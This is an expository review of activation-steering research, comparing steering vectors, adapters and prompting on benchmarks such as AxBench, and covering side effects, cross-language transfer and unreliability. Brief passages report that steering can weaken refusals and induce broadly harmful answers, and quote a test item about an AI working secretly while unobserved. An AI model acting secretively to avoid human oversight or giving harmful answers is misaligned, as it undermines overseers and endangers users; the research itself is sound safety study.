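| SKOP | 65.9 | 55.5 |
| LoRA | 55.4 | 34.2 |

Luo and colleagues also compared SKOP with LoRA while varying the number of training examples. SKOP improved truthfulness more at every size tested. As examples were added, the model's general ability stayed stable with SKOP but declined with LoRA. This supports choosing SKOP over that adapter when data is scarce, but they tried only one LoRA configuration and were steering truthfulness rather than style.

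Luo and colleagues ran a formatting test, which is closer to style. They steered the model to put its whole answer in quotation marks while retrieving a fact from a long prompt. With 16,000 tokens of context, SKOP produced the quotation marks 71.6% of the time and the right fact 88.2% of the time, compared with 36.4% and 72.6% for plain query steering. With 1,000 tokens, plain query steering produced the quotation marks slightly more often than SKOP (88.5% against 84.6%). SKOP does not transfer directly to residual-stream steering, which changes queries, keys, values and MLP outputs all at once.

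### Unintended changes in behaviour

Steering can have unintended effects even when the text stays fluent. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviours in each of three models, using only strengths that left the text intact. A judge model rated every output from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50% of the pairs of steered and rated behaviours showed a side effect, which is about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median effect was only 0.20 to 0.25 points, but steering in random directions moved scores by about 0.007.

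In Gemma 3 4B, a vector for taking initiative also affected 36 other behaviours. Steering tended to make answers more elaborate or more terse, whatever behaviour the vector was for, and this pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the effects of steering. Anyone steering tone should therefore check whether the answers have also become more or less detailed.

Raw cosine similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, although comparing vectors this way is a common precaution, based on the assumption that similar vectors have similar effects. One reason is that side effects can depend on which of the two traits is steered, while cosine similarity is the same in either order. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

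Ong and colleagues predict side effects from unsteered text instead. They fit a matrix W that estimates a later layer's activation from an earlier one, and train a linear probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The predicted effect of steering vector v on that behaviour is

(Wv)·r

The predictions gave the right direction of change for 68 to 78% of the strongest predicted effects, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. They were less useful for estimating the size of the change. The ratings are also uncertain, since human raters reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of the 15 behaviours checked.

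Ong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that steering toward particular output styles can weaken a model's refusals. They also found that a low cosine similarity between a steering vector and the refusal direction did not show that the vector was safe.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found that some but not all vectors associated with one narrow task made models give harmful answers on many unrelated subjects. This happened in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The experiments do not show that ordinary style vectors have this effect.

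The harm was greatest at moderate strengths, where the answers were still coherent. At the highest strength, no answer counted as both harmful and coherent, but only 4 of 313 answers were coherent. A low rate of harmful answers at high strength can therefore mean that the answers have become incoherent, so a safety test needs to measure coherence as well.

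## How the methods compare on the same tests

Most of the results so far come from separate studies, each with its own task, model and judge, so their success rates are not comparable. Two benchmarks apply many methods to the same concepts. AxBench compares steering with prompting and finetuning. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) extends AxBench's approach to 23 methods, a wider range of side effects and four more languages.

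### The AxBench test

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from existing labels for sparse autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models, which have 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tested two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per layer. One label on the full list is "terms related to programming errors and error handling".

Each concept comes with 144 training examples. Half are answers GPT-4o-mini wrote when told to work the concept in, and half are ordinary answers from the Gemma model itself. A full set costs less than one cent to generate.

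To test a method, the researchers steered Gemma toward a concept while it answered ten everyday instructions, at 14 different strengths. GPT-4o-mini then gave each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it contained the concept, how closely it related to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

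Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. If any score is 0, the overall score is also 0, so scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. The ordinary average would be 1.33 in both cases.

Two answers from a later experiment by Jørgensen and Hansen show the effect. With an alcohol feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. It scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. With a China feature turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. It again scored 2 for the concept, but the answer had nothing to do with the question, so the overall score was 0.

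Wu and colleagues used five of the ten instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other five to score it. The table shows averages over the four layers. The detection score is the AUROC for distinguishing texts with the concept from texts without it.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
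| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means averaged 0.24, so it failed on most answers or did poorly on nearly all of them. For example, a method would get that average if one answer in five scored 1.2 and the rest scored 0. Full finetuning scored 0.676, but limited resources meant the researchers tested it on only 20 concepts per layer in the smaller model.

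Prompting gained most from the larger model, with its score rising from about 0.71 to 1.07, while LoReFT rose only from 0.71 to 0.77 and LoRA fell slightly. ReFT-r1, which adds a single trained vector, nearly matched LoRA on the concepts from layer 10 of the smaller model (0.633 against 0.637) but fell well behind it at layer 31 of the larger one (0.401 against 0.580). Prompting relies on a model's ability to follow instructions, so its lead could be even wider in newer models.

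Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. Linear probes show a similar gap between detection and steering.

### Is the test fair?

Every concept in the list is the label of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, which should favour SAEs, but the labels are often poor. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract properties, and that this explains at least part of the SAEs' low scores.

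The labels also limit what AxBench can show about style. A classifier that only counted words reached a detection score of 0.914, so vocabulary alone identifies most of these concepts. A method good at inserting words about programming errors may not be good at making a text formal. Prompting had no clear lead in the earlier sentiment experiments on summaries and film reviews.

The training data may put the difference in means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so the difference between their averages reflects the two models' writing styles as well as the concept. The negative examples also answer different instructions from the positive ones. Yang and colleagues avoided both problems by having one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, answer each instruction with and without the concept. The difference in means still did far worse than prompting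 or adapters, so the mismatched data was probably not the main cause of its poor results.

Steering methods had an advantage because they could use whichever of 14 strengths the judge scored highest, while prompting and the adapters had only one setting. But the judge scored only five short answers, each on a three-point scale, so the choice of strength was noisy, and a poor choice could greatly lower the score of a method that is sensitive to strength.

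The judge is another source of error. Yang and colleagues describe a check in which five people each rated 30 steered texts. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the judge's. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another person, but the people did not agree closely with one another. Averaging over 500 concepts removes much of the random error, but not any consistent bias in the judge's ratings toward certain kinds of text.

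The scores also depend on the judge's prompts. For the instruction score, the judge rates only whether an answer is on the same topic as the instruction, not whether it is coherent or informative. When Jørgensen and Hansen asked a steered model to draw a house out of text characters, it filled most of the drawing with the word "hypertrophy" and still received an instruction score of 2. Its concept score was 0, even though the feature's label was "training", which is closely related to hypertrophy, or muscle growth. The judge also gave a concept score of 0 to a code comment in Spanish when the target was "spain".

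### The case for better SAE features

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders because of how it chose and labelled features. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that users gave posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum.

Their procedure predicts that a post has a given tag if the share of its tokens on which a feature is active passes a threshold. It scores these predictions against the real tags with a version of the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of tagged posts found. The researchers dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts. They also dropped features with a low output score, which is Arad and colleagues' measure of how strongly a feature promotes its own words. They then kept the 50 best-matching pairs of features and tags.

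The 9-billion-parameter Gemma, when steered with these features, scored about as high on several forums as it had with LoRA in AxBench. For that model, AxBench reported average scores of roughly 0.59 for LoRA and 0.17 for sparse autoencoders. The output score made only a modest difference, and so did how sparse the autoencoders were, which might otherwise have explained their poor results in AxBench.

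Jørgensen and Hansen also set a separate strength for each feature. They present this as a departure from AxBench, although Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept in AxBench too. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more data to choose each strength, with 20 answers at each of 20 strengths.

A bigger problem is that the LoRA scores come from the original AxBench concepts, which use automatic labels. The new concepts, which use Stack Exchange tags, are simpler, and prompting also scored higher on them. LoRA might have too, but the researchers did not train it on them. The experiment therefore shows that SAE steering on the new concepts can reach LoRA's score on the original ones, not that the two methods are equally good on the same task.

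Easier labels do not explain the whole improvement. Prompting had a large lead over SAEs in the concept score with the automatic labels, but most of that gap closed with the new ones. This suggests that the procedure had found features that produce the tagged topics. Prompting's remaining lead in the overall score must then come mainly from fluency and relevance to the instruction.

The two studies also select concepts differently. AxBench fixes the concepts first and tests every method on all of them, while the new procedure keeps the features that best match some tag. The new procedure's results are therefore strong evidence that sparse autoencoders contain some good steering directions, but weaker evidence that they contain one for the style a user wants.

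Jørgensen and Hansen concede that prompting works better than steering with features. They describe such steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see it as more useful for checking what a feature does than for controlling a product. They also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same approach.

### Twenty-three methods and eleven side effects

AxBench measures damage only through fluency and relevance to the instruction. Yang and colleagues tested the same two Gemma models for a wider range of side effects, applying every single-layer method at layer 20. Their 11 measures cover relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, truthfulness, strict instruction-following, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

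For a measure on which higher is better, the damage is

(score without steering − score with steering) / range of the scale

The sign is reversed when lower is better. The composite side effect is the plain average of all 11, so a low composite can hide a clear loss in one area. For example, if steering lowered fluency from 1.8 to 1.4 out of 2 and changed nothing else, the damage to fluency would be 0.2 but the composite would be only 0.018.

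One recent steering method, A-PSR, did beat prompting on AxBench's overall score. It learns to mimic the effect of a prompt, acts at every layer and adjusts its strength at each token. On English instructions, it improved the overall score by 0.95 in the small model and 1.18 in the large one, compared with 0.84 and 1.03 for prompting. But it also worsened the 11 side-effect measures by an average of 11% of their ranges in the small model and 12% in the large one.

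None of the steering methods expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. To check whether this depended on giving the 11 measures equal weight, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. In 99.8% of the draws for the small model and 99.9% for the large one, no other combination of method and strength was better than prompting on both counts. The figures fell to 89% and 92% when they used weights that concentrated on a few measures, so someone who cares about only one or two side effects could have a reason to prefer steering.

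The wording of the prompt mattered too. DeepSeek wrote the main prompts, one for each concept. Yang and colleagues also tried a fixed, blunter instruction to include the concept even if it made no sense. In the large model, this raised the gain in the concept score from 1.08 to 1.45, slightly above A-PSR's 1.41, but it also raised the loss in relevance from 0.04 to 0.51, compared with 0.20 for A-PSR. A-PSR was the better choice by these measures for a user who wants a very strong effect.

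Several methods slightly raised the small model's MMLU score when the steering was weak. When the researchers reversed the steering direction, the improvement disappeared or became a loss. This suggests that some concepts are linked to the abilities MMLU tests, because if any small disturbance helped, steering in either direction would have raised the score.

### Carrying the effect into other languages

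Yang and colleagues next gave the steered models the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They used 50 concepts with 20 instructions each, and kept the steering strength that had worked best in English. Retention is the average gain in these four languages divided by the gain in English, with each gain measured against an unsteered model in the same language.

| Method | 2B: English gain | 2B: gain in other languages | 2B: retention | 9B: English gain | 9B: retention |
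|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.844 | 0.846 | 100% | 1.028 | 95% |
| A-PSR | 0.947 | 0.867 | 92% | 1.180 | 96% |
| LoRA | 0.798 | 0.735 | 92% | 0.690 | 94% |
| LoReFT | 0.877 | 0.694 | 79% | 0.917 | 80% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.449 | 0.295 | 66% | 0.576 | 61% |
| Difference in means | 0.219 | 0.101 | 46% | 0.346 | 88% |

In the small model, prompting kept all of its English gain in the other languages, and LoRA and A-PSR kept about 92%. The difference in means lost more than half of its gain because the vector did more damage to relevance and fluency. The loss of relevance rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. The vector's effect on the concept score barely changed, from 0.314 to 0.309.

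In the small model, 13 methods had a large enough English gain to compare. Of these, 11 damaged relevance more in the other languages than in English, and nine damaged fluency more. Someone who tunes a vector in English and then uses it in Korean may therefore need to lower its strength, even if it still has the intended effect.

The comparison is slightly unfair to steering methods with adjustable strength. Yang and colleagues chose each strength using the same English scores they reported, which can inflate the English gain and therefore lower retention. This doesn't affect prompting and LoRA, which had no strength to choose.

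Retention also depends on the size of the model. The difference in means kept 88% of its gain in the larger Gemma, perhaps because that model writes the other languages better and has more fluency to lose. The linear probe retained 123% there, but its English gain was only 0.21. Retention alone is a poor guide to which method works best, because even a weak effect can carry over fully to other languages.

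### The intervention and the way it is fitted

A steering method consists of a form of intervention, such as adding a fixed vector at one layer or changing a weight matrix, and an estimator, which is the procedure that calculates the intervention's values from data. The same form can have different estimators. For example, a fixed vector can be calculated as a difference in means or trained by gradient descent.

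Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cites an earlier note, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, as evidence that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than differences in means while preserving text quality. One of the note's tasks was positive sentiment, so the claim is not limited to topics.

In AxBench, the difference in means, the linear probe, the SAE feature and ReFT-r1 all steer by adding a multiple of one vector at the same layer, and the researchers choose the strength in the same way. Their scores range from 0.098 to 0.543, and these differences must come from how each method finds its vector. ReFT-r1 and LoRA have different forms, but their scores differ by only 0.072. AxBench is therefore good evidence that difference-in-means vectors do worse than trained adapters, but weak evidence that steering vectors in general do.

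Wu and colleagues also obtained good vectors for a model without training on examples of the concept in that model. They trained ReFT-r1 vectors for thousands of concepts in both Gemmas and fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from one set to the other. For concepts left out of the fitting, vectors mapped from the small model to the large one scored 0.541, compared with 0.630 for vectors trained directly in the large one. The difference in means scored 0.322 at the same layer, despite using 144 examples of each concept, so other fixed vectors can evidently do much better.

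Training by gradient descent does not guarantee good steering, however. AxBench also includes a supervised steering vector, trained to make the positive examples more probable. It has the same form as the others but scored only 0.026, the lowest of all. Unlike ReFT-r1, it had no fixed length during training, and the researchers found it hard to steer with when they imposed a fixed length. In Yang and colleagues' English test, the same kind of vector gained 0.36 in the small model, more than the difference in means, but only 0.06 in the large one. Details such as the training objective and the vector's length can matter as much as whether the vector is trained at all.

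The form of an intervention also affects its results, even when the estimator stays the same. Yang and colleagues tested PSR at one layer and at all layers. In the small model, PSR gained 0.32 in English at one layer and 0.95 at all layers. In the large model, the gains were 0.93 and 1.18. Wu and colleagues compared two ways of using the same SAE features. Adding the feature's direction scored 0.165 on average, while clamping scored 0.088. SAE results therefore depend partly on how researchers apply a feature, as well as on which feature they choose.

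The examples used to compute a direction can also change the result. Wang and colleagues analyzed GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small Qwen model. They found that, for the same form of edit, a direction computed from Astra's short, artificial examples of looping worked substantially better than one computed from the model's real attempts at problems.

The order of the estimators also depends on how much data they have. When Yang and colleagues repeated their training with 24 examples per concept instead of 144, the order reversed in the larger Gemma, where the difference in means gained 0.21 and LoRA only 0.09. LoRA's training settings may not have suited such a small set. In the smaller Gemma, LoRA stayed ahead, gaining 0.39 against 0.03 for the difference in means. The 0.03 gain was smaller than its typical variation between sets of 24 examples (0.04), so a different sample could have eliminated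 it.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that researchers should treat interpretability methods as statistical estimators, report their uncertainty and test them against alternative explanations. They point out that probes and sparse autoencoders can produce plausible results even on networks with random weights.

Yang and colleagues' suite includes a control of this kind, a difference in means computed after shuffling the labels, which leaves the vector with no information about the target. It changed the overall score by −0.01 in the small model and 0.03 in the large one. Several published methods did hardly any better on these concepts. Spherical Steering, which rotates activations toward a direction without changing their length, raised the score by 0.05 in the small model and 0.02 in the large one. AUSteer, which adjusts selected components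 of the model, did not raise it in either. These methods may work better on the tasks they were designed for.

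## How reliably steering carries over to new inputs

A steering vector can have a good average effect and still fail on many individual inputs. Most of the results so far are averages, usually over prompts similar to the examples used to build the vector. Anyone relying on a vector also needs to know whether it works on every input of that kind, whether it still works when the wording changes, whether the same method works in other models, and whether the vector affects other tasks that involve the same trait. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from multiple-choice questions and one-word answers, so applying it to style or sentiment takes care.

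### Inputs that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed account of how steering effects vary from input to input. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 sets of two-choice questions about personality, politics, ethics and attitudes related to AI safety. One question asks whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved". Answering "Yes" shows the trait in this dataset, which is believing that no humans are watching.

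To build a vector for a trait, the researchers filled in one answer or the other, recorded the activations at the answer letter, and took the difference in means. They then asked the model new questions from the same dataset and used its next-token scores to compute its propensity toward the trait:

m = score of the answer that shows the trait − score of the other answer

Tan and colleagues measured m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of this line is the steerability. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable, because a push toward the trait makes the trait's answer less likely compared with the other one. The line describes only this range, and some vectors change their meaning at higher strengths. Here are two invented inputs:

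| Input | m at α = −1 | m at α = 0 | m at α = 1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Question 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The average steerability of 0.55 makes steering look successful, even though it shifted the model away from the trait's answer on question 2. However, steering does not always change the model's answer on an anti-steerable input. On question 2, the trait's answer still scores higher at a strength of 1, but by a smaller margin.

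Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several of them almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. In datasets where steering worked well, most inputs had steerability close to a single positive value. In datasets where it worked less well, the values often formed two clusters, and sometimes one was negative.

The answer labels were part of the cause. Suppose a vector raises m by 0.5 because of the trait, but also shifts m by 0.8 towards whichever answer is labelled B. Then m rises by 1.3 when B is the trait's answer and falls by 0.3 when A is. If A is the trait's answer for half of the inputs, that half is anti-steerable, although the average change is still 0.5.

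Tan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by assigning the trait's answer to each letter equally often when they built the vectors. The models were still easier to steer toward some labels than others, and the favoured label differed between datasets. In some datasets, the letters and the words "Yes" and "No" explained a large part of the variation, but in others most of it had no known cause. Correcting a model's general preference for one letter would not help, because the correction would change m by the same amount at every strength and leave the slope unchanged.

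None of the 40 datasets concerns tone or sentiment, and this bias does not directly apply to free text, which has no answer letters. But a style vector can pick up other accidental differences between its examples. For instance, a sentiment vector that partly represents good food might work better on text about restaurants than on text about laptops.

The closest figure for style is more encouraging. When Du and colleagues steered the tone of single sentences, at most 7.2% of comparisons went in the wrong direction. But they used strong steering, which could be less reliable at lower strengths or on longer texts.

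### Predicting which vectors will fail

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether the examples used to build a vector cause these failures. Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes the same experiments more fully. The experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets from the same collection. Steering moved about a third of the test inputs the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

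Each pair of examples gives one difference between two activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. One predictor of whether steering works is how closely the individual differences align with that average, measured by mean cosine similarity. The table shows two invented sets in which every difference has the same length.

| Differences | Steering vector | Length of the vector | Mean cosine |
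|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned: (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Scattered: (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.32 |

The vector is close to each pair's difference in the aligned set. In the scattered set, the larger part of each difference cancels, so the vector leaves out most of what separates the two texts in either pair. Some differences may also point against the average. For example, adding a third difference of (−3, 0) to the aligned set changes the vector to (1, 0), which points in the opposite direction to the third difference.

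Across the 36 datasets, those with higher agreement tended to have larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. Braun also compared the length of the individual differences with the length of the steering vector. On average, the differences were about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences had the same length, their mean cosine with the steering vector would be the inverse of this ratio, or roughly 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable.

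Sentiment does fairly well by this measure. Squaring the cosine gives the share of a difference's squared length that lies along the vector, so the shares Du and colleagues measured for sentiment correspond to cosines of about 0.41 to 0.55. These are close to the value for the most steerable multiple-choice datasets, though the comparison is rough because the models and kinds of text differ.

Agreement and steerability are linked partly because these experiments add the average difference without rescaling it. When the differences cancel, their average is shorter, so the same α has less effect. But a shorter vector does not explain why some inputs move the wrong way, and agreement predicted those too.

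The other predictor is how well the steering vector separates the two classes. Braun measured the position of every activation along the vector and computed

d' = distance between the class averages / standard deviation within the classes

where the standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two classes' variances. If the averages are 4 apart and the standard deviation is 1, d' is 4 and the classes barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 4, d' is 1. With normally distributed activations, about 31% of the negative examples then already lie on the positive side of the midpoint. A shift of one fixed size will carry some activations far beyond the usual positive range and leave others well short of it. Datasets with a higher d' had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

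Changing the prompts used to build the vectors did not make steering reliable. Braun built vectors from the same questions in seven formats, which varied in whether they included a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, and five worked examples. Cosine similarities between vectors from different formats were as low as 0.07 and no higher than 0.86. Yet the vectors had similar average effects, and each format moved between 29% and 43% of the inputs in the wrong direction.

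Formats with instructions or worked examples produced differences that agreed more closely with one another, but the resulting vectors were no more reliable. Perhaps an instruction shifts every activation in a similar way, whether or not the model uses that shift when it answers. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing traits within one format, but high agreement does not guarantee that a vector will work.

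The vectors from different formats mostly worked well on the same datasets, but much less often on the same individual inputs. One vector may steer an input correctly when another moves it the wrong way, so averaging vectors from several formats could help.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested these ideas on 38 datasets and six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The datasets covered personas, truthfulness and safety. They computed each predictor from one half of a dataset, at different layers, and measured steerability on the other half. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

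SNR = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative activations)

The total variance is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in an activation. In the invented example, suppose the negative text in every pair has the activation (0, 0), so each positive activation equals the difference for its pair. The aligned set then has an SNR of 9/1 = 9, and the scattered set has an SNR of 1/9 ≈ 0.11.

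Within each model, steerability correlated with both the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), at 0.69 to 0.82, and the mean cosine, at 0.63 to 0.82. The correlation with SNR was still 0.74 after controlling for differences between datasets or between layers. On the persona datasets, SNR predicted steerability better than the vector's squared length did in most models, so the arithmetic effect of a shorter vector does not fully explain the relationship.

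To find out what SNR captures, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from a known concept direction mixed with many others. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched the true direction, but a correlation of only −0.33 with the number of other directions active at once, and almost none with how much the directions overlapped. A low SNR may therefore mean that the vector has missed the concept. But the artificial data contained one true direction for the concept, and a real trait might not have one.

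A researcher can compute SNR and the mean cosine before generating any text, so they are quick checks for a style vector too. But the evidence for them so far is correlational and comes from choices between two answers. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not measure fluency, so a vector with a high SNR could still damage free text.

### New wording

Tan and colleagues also tested vectors under changed prompts. They built each vector with an ordinary system prompt, then applied it after adding text that encouraged or discouraged the trait, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." Datasets where steering worked well under the original prompt were mostly those where it worked well under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The effects were weaker on average under the new prompts, especially in Qwen.

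Vectors carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between the gap in behaviour and the vector's relative success was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. This pattern is inconvenient because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it would not otherwise produce.

These added sentences argue for or against the trait, so they change more than the wording. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) isolated the effect of rewording using 12 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. Nadaf tested six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. To make a vector for a task, Nadaf ran a model on prompts with 15 correct worked examples and on prompts with 15 incorrect ones, then took the difference in mean activations at the last token.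 Adding the vector to a prompt without examples should make the model perform the task.

Each task had eight templates, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Nadaf built a vector with each template and tested it on the other seven, which gave 4,032 combinations of template pair, task and model. The table shows average accuracy for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, at the best layer and strength.

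| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Plurals | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Capitals | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |

Nadaf found that rewording the prompt did little harm on most tasks where steering worked at all. Vectors carried over equally well between templates of the same style and between different styles, such as questions and code-like notation. Success on a vector's own template best predicted its success on other templates, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.93. The cosine between two templates' vectors hardly helped to predict success, explaining at most another 1.1% of the variance after Nadaf accounted for the task.

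Nadaf then asked whether steering fails because the model lacks the information for the answer or because the vector fails to bring it out. To test this, Nadaf used the logit lens, which takes activations from earlier layers and converts them into token scores using the model's own final step. Nadaf counted an answer as readable if it was among the ten highest-scoring tokens more than 10% of the time at some layer. The table shows the 72 combinations of task and model.

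| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf expected many cases in which the answer was readable but steering failed, and found only three. In ten cases, steering worked even though the logit lens did not reveal the answer at any layer. For capitals in the base Llama model, steering reached up to 88% accuracy, while the lens revealed the answer at most 5.6% of the time. Steering also worked best at early layers, long before most answers became readable. Nadaf concludes that these vectors act like instructions that later layers carry out, rather than pushing directly toward the answer.

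The test leaves the original question mostly open, because four failures are too few to show why steering fails. Four is probably an undercount, since ten of the 72 combinations miss the 10% threshold for successful steering when accuracy is averaged across the eight templates. As Nadaf acknowledges, the logit lens can also miss information that early layers hold in another form.

The only sentiment task was to rewrite a text with the opposite sentiment, and average accuracy ranged from 4.5% to 19.8% across the models. This is weak evidence against sentiment steering because the task requires a rewrite several words long and Nadaf scored it by looking for the expected text, so a good rewrite with different wording could count as wrong.

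Moving from artificial to natural text may affect sentiment steering more than rewording does. The difference in means that Tigges and colleagues tested could reverse the predicted sentiment of most template reviews but of few phrases from real reviews. Changing the language can damage the text even more, as when the smaller Gemma model lost fluency outside English.

### Other models

A steering method that works in one model can fail in another, even when researchers build a new vector for each model. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

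Two of the methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. One adds a function vector, made from the outputs of selected attention heads. The other takes an activation, called a task vector, from a prompt with examples and substitutes it for the activation in a prompt without them. The tasks were again short, such as opposites, past tenses, capitals and single-word translations. The table shows how many combinations of model and task exceeded a given share of the model's accuracy with five worked examples.

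| Method | Passed 50% | Passed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Even with the best layer, strength and number of heads, function vectors came close to the worked examples in only about half of the combinations. The best settings also varied. The method depends on a few heads carrying most of the information about a task, but in Mistral 7B v0.3, a function vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Models with further training after pretraining did better on average with function vectors but worse with task vectors. The researchers found no pattern in features such as the number of layers or vocabulary size that explained the differences.

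The third method, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual by favouring words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one, rather than by adding a vector. On one measure of truthfulness, it raised the first 7-billion-parameter Llama's score from 26% to 32%, but it left most other models' scores unchanged and lowered Qwen 2 72B's from 44% to 39%.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Tan and colleagues, who found that steerability was mostly a property of the dataset. The rank correlation between their Llama and Qwen models was 0.77, but a rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets. The same traits can be the easiest to steer in both models even if the size of the effect differs greatly.

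In Nadaf's tests, steering worked similarly well across models on some tasks but not on others. Steering produced correct plurals at least 84.5% of the time in all six models. When the task was to name the broader category a word belongs to, steering succeeded 90.2% of the time in the base Gemma model but 8.5% in the base Llama model. Differences in the models' abilities may explain part of this gap. Within each model, steering worked best on tasks the model could already partly do without it, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.87.

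The vectors may also work differently inside different models. In the Mistral models, adding a vector often made the right answer readable with the logit lens at later layers. For the colours of objects, one template's vector raised the share of readable answers from 1.2% to 91.8%. For the Llama and Gemma tasks where the answer had been unreadable, steering barely changed its readability.

Neither Nadaf nor Da Silva and colleagues tested writing style, but style results also vary between models. For example, the first-order vectors of Kunda and colleagues produced the target style much more often in a small Qwen model than in a small Gemma model. A success rate published for one model is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in another.

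### The same trait in another task

A vector for a trait should affect every task in which that trait matters. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this for risk-taking in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They added the same vector, at the same strength, while each model answered questionnaires about itself and while it played two games. The model decides how many cards to turn over in one game and how far to pump up a balloon in the other. Going further can earn more but also risks a loss.

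The researchers built vectors in nine ways, from four kinds of source, and compared their effects with those of random directions. The table shows the median effect, in standard deviations of the random directions' effects. An effect had to exceed 3.5 standard deviations to count.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
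| The model's own risky and cautious choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering vectors built from descriptions and personality profiles changed how the model described itself in 31 of 40 tests, but changed its choices in none of 40. Stronger steering did not change this. Vectors built from the model's own choices showed the opposite pattern and changed its choices in all 16 tests, but they kept only 7% of their effect when applied to a different game.

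Only the vectors from instructions affected both choices and self-description. One of these instructions was "Flip as many cards as possible", so the vector might simply have favoured larger numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed 12 directions for superficial cues, such as quantities and answer formats, the vectors from instructions kept 32% of their effect on choices, while those from the model's own choices kept 74%.

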